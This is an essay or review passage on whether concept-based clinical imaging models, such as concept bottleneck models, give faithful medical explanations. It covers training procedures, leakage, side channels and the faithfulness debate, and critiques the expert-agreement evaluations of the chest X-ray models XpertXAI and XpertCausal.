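# Are concept-based clinical models faithful to medical reasoning, or do they only comply with their built-in concepts?

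## How concept-based clinical models work

A concept-based clinical model is a machine-learning system that makes medical predictions using findings a doctor would recognise. An ordinary neural network might take a chest X-ray and output a probability of heart failure. A concept-based model also outputs scores for named findings, called *concepts*, such as an enlarged heart or areas of opacity in the lungs, and links its prediction to them. In the most widely studied design, the *concept bottleneck model*, the system computes its prediction from the concept scores alone.

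Concept-based models are appealing because most deep networks give clinicians no way to check how they arrived at an answer. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that are transparent by design from methods applied to a finished network, such as heat maps laid over the image. Concept bottleneck models are intended to be transparent by design. But their explanations come in clinical language because the designers put it there, and a model built to output "enlarged heart" will output that term however it processed the image. Whether the result counts as medical reasoning depends a good deal on how developers build the model's two parts and what each part learns from.

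### The encoder and the label head

The input $x$ might be the pixels of an X-ray. A *concept encoder* $g$ turns $x$ into a list of $k$ scores, one for each concept. A *label head* $f$ turns those scores into a diagnosis. The prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, so the head's only information about the patient is the $k$ scores.

The encoder is usually much larger than the head. It is a deep network that nobody can read directly, while the head is often a single layer of weights. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 works and found that a single layer was the most common choice. It calls the result selective interpretability. A reader can follow the step from findings to diagnosis if the head is simple enough, but the step from pixels to findings is as opaque as in any other deep network. The design also assumes that the concepts capture everything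 in the image that is relevant to the diagnosis.

In 2009, systems for recognising faces and animals used human-named attributes as an intermediate step, but networks trained to go directly from pixels to answers later proved more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the modern form of the design, with a simple way to restore the intermediate step. The method resizes one layer of an existing network to have $k$ neurons, one for each concept, and adds a training penalty that pulls each neuron's output towards the value of its concept.

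Their medical test case was grading knee osteoarthritis, with 36,369 data points and ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The best bottleneck models had an average error (root mean square) of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for a standard network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The task was a favourable one, however, because radiologists assign the knee grade by looking at these same findings, so the concept list came close to defining the answer. On a second task, telling 200 bird species apart, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of photographs and the standard network 17.5%.

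Work on these models has grown quickly since. Knab and colleagues count two papers from 2020 in their survey and fifty from 2025.

### A worked example: three findings in a skin lesion

Dermatologists examining a possible melanoma look for visual patterns such as a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish film over the pigment), irregular streaks (uneven dark lines, typically near the edge) and regression structures (pale, scar-like areas where part of the lesion has faded). Suppose a small bottleneck model has these three concepts and a linear head. The numbers in this example are invented.

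For one photograph the encoder gives 0.9 for the veil, 0.2 for the streaks and 0.6 for regression. The head has weights of 2, 1 and 1, and a constant term, the bias, of −2. The total is

$$2(0.9) + 1(0.2) + 1(0.6) - 2 = 0.6.$$

The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts this total into a probability of melanoma of $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$. The terms of the sum are the explanation. The veil contributes 1.8 of the 2.6 points in favour of melanoma, regression 0.6 and the streaks 0.2.

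Suppose a dermatologist looks at the photograph and sees no regression. She can overwrite the 0.6 with 0, which drops the total to 0 and the probability to 0.50. Replacing a score by hand and recomputing the diagnosis is called an *intervention*, and Koh and colleagues stressed this feature most. Intervening shows how the head responds to a score, not how the encoder arrived at 0.6. It also changes only a value inside the model. Koh and colleagues point out that a bottleneck model can make good use of a concept that doesn't cause the disease or even lie on the causal path to it. Swelling could help predict the severity of arthritis even if inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not produce arthritis.

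### Hard, soft and logit scores

The scores in the lesion example are *soft*, meaning that each is a probability between 0 and 1. A *hard* score is either 0 or 1, and developers usually get it by thresholding the probability at 0.5. A *logit* is the unbounded number that the network produces before the logistic function converts it into a probability. The soft scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 correspond to logits of about 2.2, −1.4 and 0.4.

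The choice between hard and soft scores affects the diagnosis. With hard scores, the lesion's scores become 1, 0, 1, the total rises to 1, and the probability of melanoma rises to about 0.73, because an uncertain 0.6 for regression now counts as much as a certainty. Soft scores preserve that uncertainty, but they can also carry information unrelated to doubt about the finding, a problem known as leakage. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found more leakage in soft scores than in hard ones.

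Giving the model's head logits instead of probabilities tends to improve accuracy but makes interventions awkward. When Koh and colleagues connected the bird model's head to probabilities instead, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. A person correcting a probability can enter 0 or 1, but no logit clearly means "present", so Koh and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the logits seen in training.

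*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that describe how a model was trained as well as its type of score. A "hard model" has binary scores and two parts that were trained separately, while a "soft model" or "logit model" has two parts that were trained together.

Many clinical findings also come in degrees. The knee concepts are graded, and radiologists rate the spiculation of a lung nodule (how spiky its margin is) from 1 to 5.

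### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires each image $x$ to be labeled with both its true concepts $c$ and its true diagnosis $y$. The concept loss $L_c$ penalizes wrong concept scores, and the task loss $L_y$ penalizes a wrong diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures.

- *Independent* training fits the encoder by minimising $L_c(g(x), c)$ and, separately, fits the head on the true concepts by minimising $L_y(f(c), y)$. The parts meet only when the model goes into use.
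- *Sequential* training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head on the encoder's own scores by minimising $L_y(f(g(x)), y)$.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising $\lambda L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)$, where the number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count relative to the diagnosis.

In independent training, the encoder and the head are trained separately. The head is trained only on perfect findings but receives imperfect ones in use. On the knee X-rays, this slightly reduced accuracy (an error of 0.435, against 0.418 for each of the other two procedures). Sequential training lets the head adapt to the encoder. If the encoder detects streaks poorly, for example, the head can put less weight on the streak score. The encoder still learns its concepts without any reference to the diagnosis.

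In joint training, errors in the diagnosis also update the encoder, which can shift a concept score away from the experts' label if the shift improves the diagnosis. Suppose melanomas in the training photographs tend to be large, and size is not on the concept list. A joint encoder can lower its task loss by slightly raising the blue-white veil score for large lesions, but the screen would still label the score "blue-white veil". Independent and sequential training don't encourage this shift because errors in the diagnosis don't update the encoder.

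How far the drift goes depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the concept loss has no effect and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle. As $\lambda$ grows, the procedure approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. When they tried 0.01 on the knees, the scores matched the radiologists' findings less closely. Two models with the same diagram and the same concepts can therefore differ in what their scores mean.

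### Where the concept labels come from

The most direct source of concept labels is an expert who marks the findings image by image. Radiologists scored the knee concepts this way, and they also rated the nodules in LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans, on eight attributes including margin, texture and calcification. When experts disagree, some developers keep the disagreement in the training target. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026) turned the ratings into fractions in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*. If three readers rate spiculation 2, 4 and 4, the target for "higher than 3" is two thirds.

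Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so chest X-ray models mostly get their labels from reports that radiologists have already written. The CheXpert collection holds 224,316 chest X-rays. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that software generated its training labels from the reports, while radiologists labelled only the small validation and test sets. Furby and colleagues treated findings that a report did not mention as absent and uncertain findings as present.

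Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used a radiologist's phrase lists to label eleven concepts. Their program searches each report for the phrases and allows for negation. For example, "hilar mass", a mass where the airways and vessels enter the lung, yields both "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum". The program takes the diagnosis labels from the same reports, so in each of the 40,083 cases the same person wrote the findings and the diagnosis.

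Labels can also come from another dataset or another model. Knab and colleagues distinguish between choosing the concepts and detecting them in an image. A large language model can choose the concepts, as in *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), where it proposes candidates and the system keeps those that score highest for relevance. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, often detects them. *CBVLM* (2025) describes a system that uses no concept training. It gives a vision-language model a short ChatGPT-written description of each clinical concept and asks whether the concept is present in the image. Some methods find patterns before naming concepts. The one in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts patterns from a trained network, then uses multimodal language models to put them into words and score them.

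Nearly all concept-based clinical models are used in medical imaging. The main uses are grading arthritis in knee X-rays, reading chest X-rays, telling benign from malignant skin lesions and lung nodules, and detecting eye diseases such as diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs.

### Variants of the design

Most variants respond to the cost of concept labels or to the accuracy that a narrow bottleneck can lose.

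A *post-hoc bottleneck* adds concepts to an already trained network, which stays frozen. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) applied this method to skin lesions, using eight concepts from Derm7pt, a separate set of annotated images. For each concept, the researchers took 50 pairs of images, one with the finding and one without, and recorded the frozen network's internal vector for every image. They then fitted a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept, and a new image's concept score is its position along that direction. A linear head uses these scores to classify the lesion as malignant or benign. On the dataset used to train the original network, adding the bottleneck lowered AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) only from 0.963 to 0.947. On a second lesion dataset, AUROC fell from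 0.821 to 0.736.

To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second predictor that works from the network's full internal vector, and summed the two outputs. The scores rose back to 0.962 and 0.801. This extra route is a *side channel*. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, define the term as any additional information from the input that reaches the head alongside the concepts. A side channel can be a residual term, as here, or the whole internal vector placed next to the concept scores, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes. In the lesion example, a side channel that contributed −1 would bring the total to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, but the three displayed findings would not change.

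The lung-nodule model of Ali and colleagues has a side channel of this type. Its output is the sum of a latent part, computed from the image features, and a concept part multiplied by a learned factor that starts near 0.35. Ali and colleagues describe the concepts mainly as a way to steer what the network learns in training, rather than as a causal account of its decisions.

*Concept embeddings* widen the bottleneck. In *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), each concept has a probability $\hat{p}$ and two vectors, $\hat{c}^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}^-$ for "absent". The head receives the mixture $\hat{p}\,\hat{c}^+ + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^-$. For a veil score of 0.9, that is nine parts of the "present" vector to one part of the "absent" vector. The model computes both vectors anew from each image, so the head can receive different vectors for two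 lesions that both score 0.9. Parisini and colleagues observe that these models compute their predictions from the vectors, whereas the user sees the probabilities.

Other changes concern the head. Rafferty and colleagues compared a decision tree, which predicts disease from findings, with a head that models how each disease produces findings. Their radiologist's table specifies which links between diseases and findings are allowed. Suppose an enlarged heart appears 10% of the time without any listed cause, and heart failure on its own produces one with probability 0.7. The probability of an enlarged heart in a patient with heart failure is then $1 - (0.9 \times 0.3) = 0.73$. The head calculates such probabilities for every combination of diseases, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely diseases from the findings.

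*Prototype networks* are a related family of models that do not need a list of findings. They compare patches of the image with stored examples from training and base the prediction on how similar they are. The explanation is "this area looks like that one", and the reader must work out which clinical finding, if any, the two areas share.

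## Compliance, plausibility and faithfulness

A concept bottleneck model can explain a melanoma diagnosis by citing a blue-white veil, and a dermatologist may well agree with the explanation. But the dermatologist could agree even if the veil played no part in the model's diagnosis.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out this distinction for language-processing software, and biomedical researchers have since adopted it. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are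 plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the software reached it.

Concept-based models need a third term, *built-in compliance*, for agreement with clinical concepts or rules that the architecture or training constraints would produce however the model reaches its answer. A knee model with ten outputs named after ten radiological findings will explain every grade in terms of those findings. It would return a score for bone spurs even if the image didn't show a knee. Designers often want compliance, and there is nothing wrong with it, but it isn't evidence about how the model works. Some published evaluations have counted it as such evidence.

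Jacovi and Goldberg give two rules for testing faithfulness. First, people should not judge it by the quality of the explanation, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Second, testers should not compare explanations with human-written "gold" answers, which record what the model should have done. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis can be as faithful as an explanation of a right one. By the second rule, concept accuracy (how often a model's scores match the experts' labels) does not measure faithfulness.

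They also argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, than to ask whether it is faithful or not. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where the two diverge.

### A black box with a lookup table

Suppose a hospital installs an ordinary deep network that classifies chest X-rays as "heart failure" or "no heart failure". A programmer then adds a table that pairs the first diagnosis with "enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs" and the second with "normal heart size, clear lungs". After each diagnosis, the software prints the matching description.

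A cardiologist would find these explanations plausible. They also comply perfectly with the textbook, because the programmer copied them from it. But they are not faithful, because the network had already made its diagnosis before the software consulted the table. Deleting the table would not change any diagnosis.

The table can score well against experts' labels even though no part of the software has measured a heart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of patients with heart failure and 10% of other patients have an enlarged heart, and that the two groups are equally large. If the network always gets the diagnosis right, the printed statement about heart size is correct for 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 85% overall.

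Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar fictional system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because a sensible-looking explanation indicates a correct answer, but the highlighting has no connection to how the system reached that answer. A more realistic example is a model with a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people, since nothing in that training ties the generated text to the model's computation.

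### What an explanation can be faithful to

We can compare the explanation "enlarged heart, therefore heart failure" with the model's computation, the evidence in the patient's X-ray, and the way cardiologists reason. For a typical patient, the lookup table's explanation matches the X-ray and the cardiologists' reasoning, but not the table's own computation.

An explanation can also match the model's computation and still be medically wrong. If an encoder gives a veil score of 0.9 to a lesion that has no veil, and the head uses that score, the explanation correctly reports the head's arithmetic but describes the patient incorrectly. If the encoder detects the veil correctly but the head counts it as a sign that the lesion is harmless, the explanation is right about the computation and the image, but no dermatologist would accept the reasoning.

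Researchers have warned against confusing these comparisons. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu, who separates describing a model's decision process from giving correct arguments for the task. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the data or the world. It also divides any explanation into evidence, which is information that comes out of the model, and interpretation, which is the meaning a person gives to that information. In the lesion example, the number 0.9 is evidence and "this lesion has a blue-white veil" is an interpretation. A concept-based model obscures this division because its designers supplied the interpretation in advance when they labelled the number.

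Even faithfulness to the model's computation has no single agreed measure. One accepted measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether the prediction holds when only the features named in the explanation are kept. Another, *comprehensiveness*, tests whether the prediction is lost when those features are removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

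In an invented example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness favour different explanations of the same prediction. A model gives a probability of 0.9 when features A, B and C are all present, 0.6 for A alone, 0.5 for B alone, 0.6 for A with C, and 0.8 for B with C. The explanation "A" scores better on sufficiency, because keeping only A gives 0.6 and keeping only B gives 0.5. The explanation "B" scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing B lowers the probability to 0.6, while removing A lowers it only to 0.8.

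Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on what the explanation is meant to show about the model. They build on the follow-up by Jacovi and Goldberg, who propose that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain that people read into it. A clinician who reads "blue-white veil, therefore melanoma" will probably think it explains how the model got from the image to the finding and from the finding to the diagnosis, but the head's arithmetic covers only the second step.

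### The argument from design

Spelled out, the argument that a concept bottleneck model reasons medically has four premises.

1. The model computes the diagnosis from the concept scores.
2. Each score carries only its named concept.
3. Each score depends on evidence of that finding in the patient's image.
4. The step from findings to diagnosis is one that a clinician would accept.

The conclusion is that the model reasons medically, meaning that it checks for the same findings a doctor would and draws the same conclusion from them. If all four premises are true, this description seems fair, at least at the level of findings and diagnoses.

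**Premise 1** requires that the model always give the same diagnosis to two images with identical concept scores ($g(x) = g(x')$ implies $\hat{y}(x) = \hat{y}(x')$). A plain bottleneck, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, guarantees this by construction. A side channel removes the guarantee, because two lesions with the same three scores can receive different diagnoses. Concept embedding models satisfy premise 1 for the vectors that reach the head, but may not satisfy it for the displayed scores.

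Under **Premise 2**, a finding's score should add no information about the diagnosis once the finding's true state is known. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because it fixes only how many numbers pass through the bottleneck. With the same architecture, a jointly trained encoder can raise the veil score for large lesions, as in the earlier example. Hard scores limit each concept to 0 or 1, but a single such digit is enough to encode "malignant". Researchers have measured this kind of leakage in trained models.

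**Premise 3** is about where a score comes from. Rizzo and colleagues point out that a network could tell zebras from salmon by their stripes and gills, or by the savanna and the river behind them. Similarly, an encoder could score "enlarged heart" from the outline of the heart or from another feature common in the same patients. Training compares the score with the label, so it doesn't favor the outline if the other feature predicts the label equally well. This can happen without any leakage. If a marker on the film happened to match heart size in every image, the encoder could produce a score with exactly the right information by reading the marker, without using the heart at all.

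**Premise 4** looks easier to secure, because a reader can inspect the weights of a single-layer head. Those weights may still be clinically absurd, such as a negative weight on blue-white veil when predicting melanoma. Designers can impose an acceptable form, as Rafferty and colleagues did with their radiologist's table of allowed links between diseases and findings. The model then complies by design, but the links are acceptable only as rules about the named concepts. A dermatologist may accept that a blue-white veil counts towards melanoma, but the model follows that rule only if its "veil" score measures veils, which depends on premises 2 and 3.

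So the architecture can ensure premise 1 if there is no side channel, but it can't ensure the other premises. Premise 1 guarantees little by itself, as we can see by moving the lookup table inside the encoder. Take the lesion model with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a bias of −2. Suppose its encoder first sorts lesions into malignant and benign, using any pixels that distinguish the two. It then outputs the scores 1, 1, 1 for every malignant lesion and 0, 0, 0 for every benign one. The head's total is 2 for malignant lesions and −2 for benign ones, which gives melanoma probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

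This model has no side channel, and a dermatologist could approve its weights. It computes the diagnosis from the concept scores, as premise 1 requires. But the encoder, which nobody can interpret, has already computed a diagnosis and derives those scores from it. The displayed sum is therefore faithful to how the head produces the diagnosis, but misleading about how the whole model reaches it.

Training is unlikely to produce an encoder that works entirely as a lookup table where findings vary a lot between patients with the same disease, because the concept loss penalises such an encoder whenever a lesion departs from the textbook pattern. A partial version, in which the encoder's estimate of the diagnosis shifts every score slightly, is much harder to rule out.

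### The case for interpretability by design

None of this makes concept-based design a bad idea, and the usual alternative, explaining a black box, has serious problems too. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known argument against such explanations. An explanation of a black box is usually a second model that approximates the first. If the second model matched the first everywhere, nobody would need the first, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which ones.

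Matching a model's outputs doesn't make an explanation faithful either. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule based on race, even though the original model never used race. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps of one picture, one offered as evidence that it contains a husky and the other that it contains a flute. In cancer imaging, Borra and colleagues report that explanations added after training are still unstable and have limited fidelity to the underlying model.

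Rudin proposes instead to constrain the model's form so that it provides its own explanation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) states the same ideal, an explanation that is inseparable from the computation. Rudin denies that such constraints must reduce accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results led the team to find errors in the data and make larger improvements.

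That argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful variables and weaker for images. But *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) argues more generally that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. Barbiero's interpretable language models perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. Concept bottlenecks have a mixed record. Koh and colleagues' model lost no accuracy on knee images, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc bottleneck lost a good deal on its second skin-lesion dataset.

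The linear head of a concept bottleneck is the kind of model Rudin recommends, but the encoder is a black box. "Blue-white veil" is a description of one of the encoder's outputs, and it can be wrong about the network, like any other explanation of a black box.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) gives a more conditional defence, aimed at medicine. Grote holds that opacity matters when it stops developers from checking whether a model will work elsewhere, or clinicians from knowing when to overrule it. Grote separates *strong* interpretability by design, which means simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from a *moderate* kind that combines deep learning with interpretable components. Because the strong kind probably can't match deep networks on medical images, Grote puts more hope in the moderate kind, which includes concept bottlenecks.

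Grote's main example is a mammography model by Barnett and colleagues that compares the margins of a breast lesion with learned prototypes. Radiologists marked the margins on some of the training images, and training penalises the model for using confounding parts of the image. Its AUROC was roughly seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote likes how close the model is to clinical reasoning but says it is unclear how it compares with an unconstrained network. He also asks whether an attention map in a network's last layers is any more faithful than one added afterwards, and admits that the line between built-in and added explanations is blurry.

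Others are more sceptical of inherent interpretability as a category. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, observe that it covers both models whose structure follows the rules of a domain and models that are transparent to an observer. A concept bottleneck model follows medicine in its list of concepts, but only its prediction head is transparent. Rizzo and colleagues reject a separate class of inherently interpretable models and place all models on a continuum. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs checking like any other. They cite attention mechanisms, which researchers treated as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

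The most exact recent account of what a built-in explanation should achieve is Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*. An explanation is *aligned* if the model directly constructs its prediction from it. This takes three conditions: the importance scores must be intrinsic to the model, only simple operations may come between them and the prediction, and the features they apply to must be fully interpretable. Lobet and Chiaromonte's own models have the form

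$$\hat{y} = a + \sum_j \pi_j(x)\, z_j,$$

where the $z_j$ are interpretable features that the user chooses and a neural network computes the weights $\pi_j(x)$ afresh for each input.

The black box with a lookup table fails because it doesn't construct its diagnosis from the printed findings. A concept bottleneck with a linear head does much better, since its weights are part of the model and the diagnosis is just a weighted sum of the findings. Lobet and Chiaromonte have doubts about the features, arguing that people's labels for what a network has learned are partly subjective and that ambiguous concepts make anything built on them hard to trust. For a clinical model, requiring fully interpretable features is close to requiring premises 2 and 3.

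Their experiments also show that an explanation can be aligned without being meaningful. They trained models to detect whether an image contained a triangle, basing each prediction on a map of important pixels. One version, with a poorly chosen final stage, classified the images accurately, but its maps picked out the triangles at close to chance level. Its explanations were still aligned by definition, because each prediction was the sum of its map. A better architecture fixed most of the problem, and training the models with correct maps for just 25 images, 3% of the training examples, also helped substantially.

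### Structure that the designers assumed

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that a model's explanation does not show how the disease itself works, however well the model predicts and however faithful the explanation is. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither involves a comparison with the structure of the phenomenon.

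In the first of three cases, networks detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays partly by reading the left-or-right markers on the films. When researchers swapped these markers between films of infected and uninfected patients, the predictions changed much more than when they swapped arbitrary patches of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. In the second case, the model relies on a shortcut such as the patient's position on the table, which tracks the diagnosis in every population that anyone can test, so more testing of the same kind would never expose it. In the third case, the model is right about every possible patient, but a second model could produce the same outputs through a different internal structure, and both would pass every test of reliability and faithfulness.

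A concept bottleneck tries to build the right structure into the model. Oh and Jin argue that this structure is a claim about the disease that the designers made when they chose the architecture, rather than something the model discovered. A faithful explanation that reports the structure therefore only repeats the designers' assumption. The constraint also fixes only which parts the computation has and how they connect, leaving open how each part works.

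Oh and Jin concede that a constraint rules out confounders at the level where it applies, because a model forced to compute through the right parts cannot use the patient's positioning in place of pathology. This seems too generous for concept bottlenecks. The architecture only forces the computation through outputs with the right names, and an output named "lung opacity" can still respond to how the patient was lying, so the concession holds only if premise 3 is already true.

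Their objection concerns scientific claims about how the world works. A hospital may not care whether a model's structure was assumed, since doctors already know, for example, that bone spurs matter in knee arthritis. The objection applies when someone cites a model's agreement with medical knowledge as evidence that it has learned to reason medically, because agreement that the designers built in can't show this.

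### Validated outcomes instead of explanations

Others would drop the demand for explanations and ask only whether the model helps patients. Grote calls this view reliabilism and credits the philosopher Alex John London with first stating it for medical AI, in 2019. London argues that medicine often has treatments that work before anyone understands why, and that explanations based on incomplete causal knowledge are often misleading. He thinks the same is true of deep learning, so regulators should judge a model as they judge other interventions, preferably by randomised trials, and accept its opacity if the results are good.

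Others add that explanations can do harm. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and warns that clinicians may mistake a plausible correlation for a cause. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object in particular to using explanations for individual patients. Explanations may help to describe a system in general, but a clinician often has only intuition to judge whether an explanation for one patient makes sense.

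Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can demand both. They also question the comparison between diagnostic models and drugs. A diagnostic model may be more like an X-ray machine, which only trained specialists may operate because we want to control its failures. Trials are also slow and expensive, so using explanations to catch a clinically absurd model beforehand saves time and money.

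Grote replies to London that trial results generalize less well for models than for drugs. A drug's average effect often carries over to ordinary practice, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. In Thailand, a retinal model that had outperformed specialists during training could not grade many images because of poor lighting at a hospital. Good average performance also doesn't show that the model is right about a particular patient.

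I find these replies convincing against the idea that trials make explanations pointless, but they all rely on the explanations being faithful.

The lookup table would show every reviewer a textbook explanation, so reviewers could not use it to spot an absurd model before a trial or to notice when the lighting changed.

Cinà and colleagues point out that a variable in a patient's electronic record, such as glucose, has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it was sensible to rely on it. In an image, however, a highlighted area may look like a kidney to the reader while the network responds to something else there. A concept bottleneck appears to turn the image into a record, with entries for heart size and fluid in the lungs. If premises 2 and 3 are true, a clinician can read those entries like a glucose result. Otherwise, the clinician has the same problem as with the highlighted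 kidney, and the printed concept name makes it harder to notice.

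## Agreement with experts that the design produces

Developers often cite a score for agreement between a model's explanations and a clinician's as evidence that the model reasons medically. The model's design can fix part or all of that score before training begins. Two examples are XpertXAI and its successor, XpertCausal, chest X-ray models from one group at the University of Edinburgh and NHS Lothian. Both learn from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. XpertXAI takes the words of every explanation from a radiologist's list of findings. In XpertCausal, a radiologist also decides which findings may count towards which disease, and the evaluation then compares the model with those decisions.

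### Sixty X-rays and one radiologist

XpertXAI sorts X-rays into six classes: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax (air around the lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) report in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* that a radiologist spent about 20 minutes listing the findings that go with these classes. The list became 17 concepts. An encoder scores each concept, and a decision tree turns the scores into a diagnosis. The user sees the two highest-scoring concepts as the explanation.

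The decision tree does not affect which two concepts appear. If the tree did not use "mass" and diagnosed cancer from "adenopathy" (swollen lymph nodes), "mass" would still appear if its score were high enough. The explanation therefore shows the concepts that the encoder scored highest, which may not be the ones that decided the diagnosis.

Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertXAI with five other methods. LIME and SHAP hide parts of an image and record how the prediction changes, while Grad-CAM works backwards through the network to find influential areas. All three produced heat maps for a standard network trained on the same X-rays. CXR-LLaVA is a vision-language model that writes radiology reports. XCBs is a concept bottleneck model that learns its concepts from reports, without an expert's list.

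A radiologist with more than ten years' experience reviewed each method's explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 cancerous and 20 healthy, and scored them from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The heat maps mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. CXR-LLaVA did fairly well on healthy X-rays but often scored low on cancerous ones, where it missed small nodules or mentioned unrelated conditions such as scoliosis. XCBs frequently scored 2 or 3 on cancerous X-rays and did worse on healthy ones. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy X-ray and most cancerous ones. The radiologist's only criticism of it was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

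XpertXAI's design gave it a large advantage in this comparison, because it can only output concepts from a radiologist's list, whereas a heat map can highlight a shoulder or the black border of the film. Five of its 17 concepts belong to lung cancer, so two concepts drawn at random would include at least one of them just over half the time. A two-row lookup table from diagnosis to concepts could do much better, since the test contained only cancers and healthy X-rays. It would output "mass, nodule" for every cancer and "unremarkable" for every healthy X-ray. The six methods tested did not include such a table, so we don't know how much of XpertXAI's lead it would have matched.

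The scale also gives low scores to some faithful explanations. If the standard network relied on something outside the lungs, as the COVID-19 networks relied on film markers, a heat map highlighting that area would be faithful, but the radiologist would correctly give it 0 for clinical relevance. The low scores could therefore reflect bad explanations, a network that relies on the wrong features, or both. Bad explanations are probably part of the cause, since the three heat-map methods ranked largely different pixels highest for the same network. The study gives hospitals good reason not to show radiologists these heat maps, but it doesn't show that XpertXAI's explanations are more faithful.

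### Scoring against the training vocabulary

The group also ran an automatic comparison on 3,590 test X-rays. Software searched each X-ray's report for the radiologist's phrases, and the group treated the concepts it found as the correct answers. XpertXAI had an F1 score of 0.842, against 0.799 for XCBs and 0.658 for CXR-LLaVA. F1 penalizes both missed concepts and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. In a later version of their paper, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) report XpertXAI's score as 0.842 in the text but 0.823 in the table. The published precision of 0.772 and recall of 0.882 produce the lower figure. The same calculation gives about 0.70 for XCBs and 0.53 for CXR-LLaVA, so the order of the three methods is more reliable than the gaps between them.

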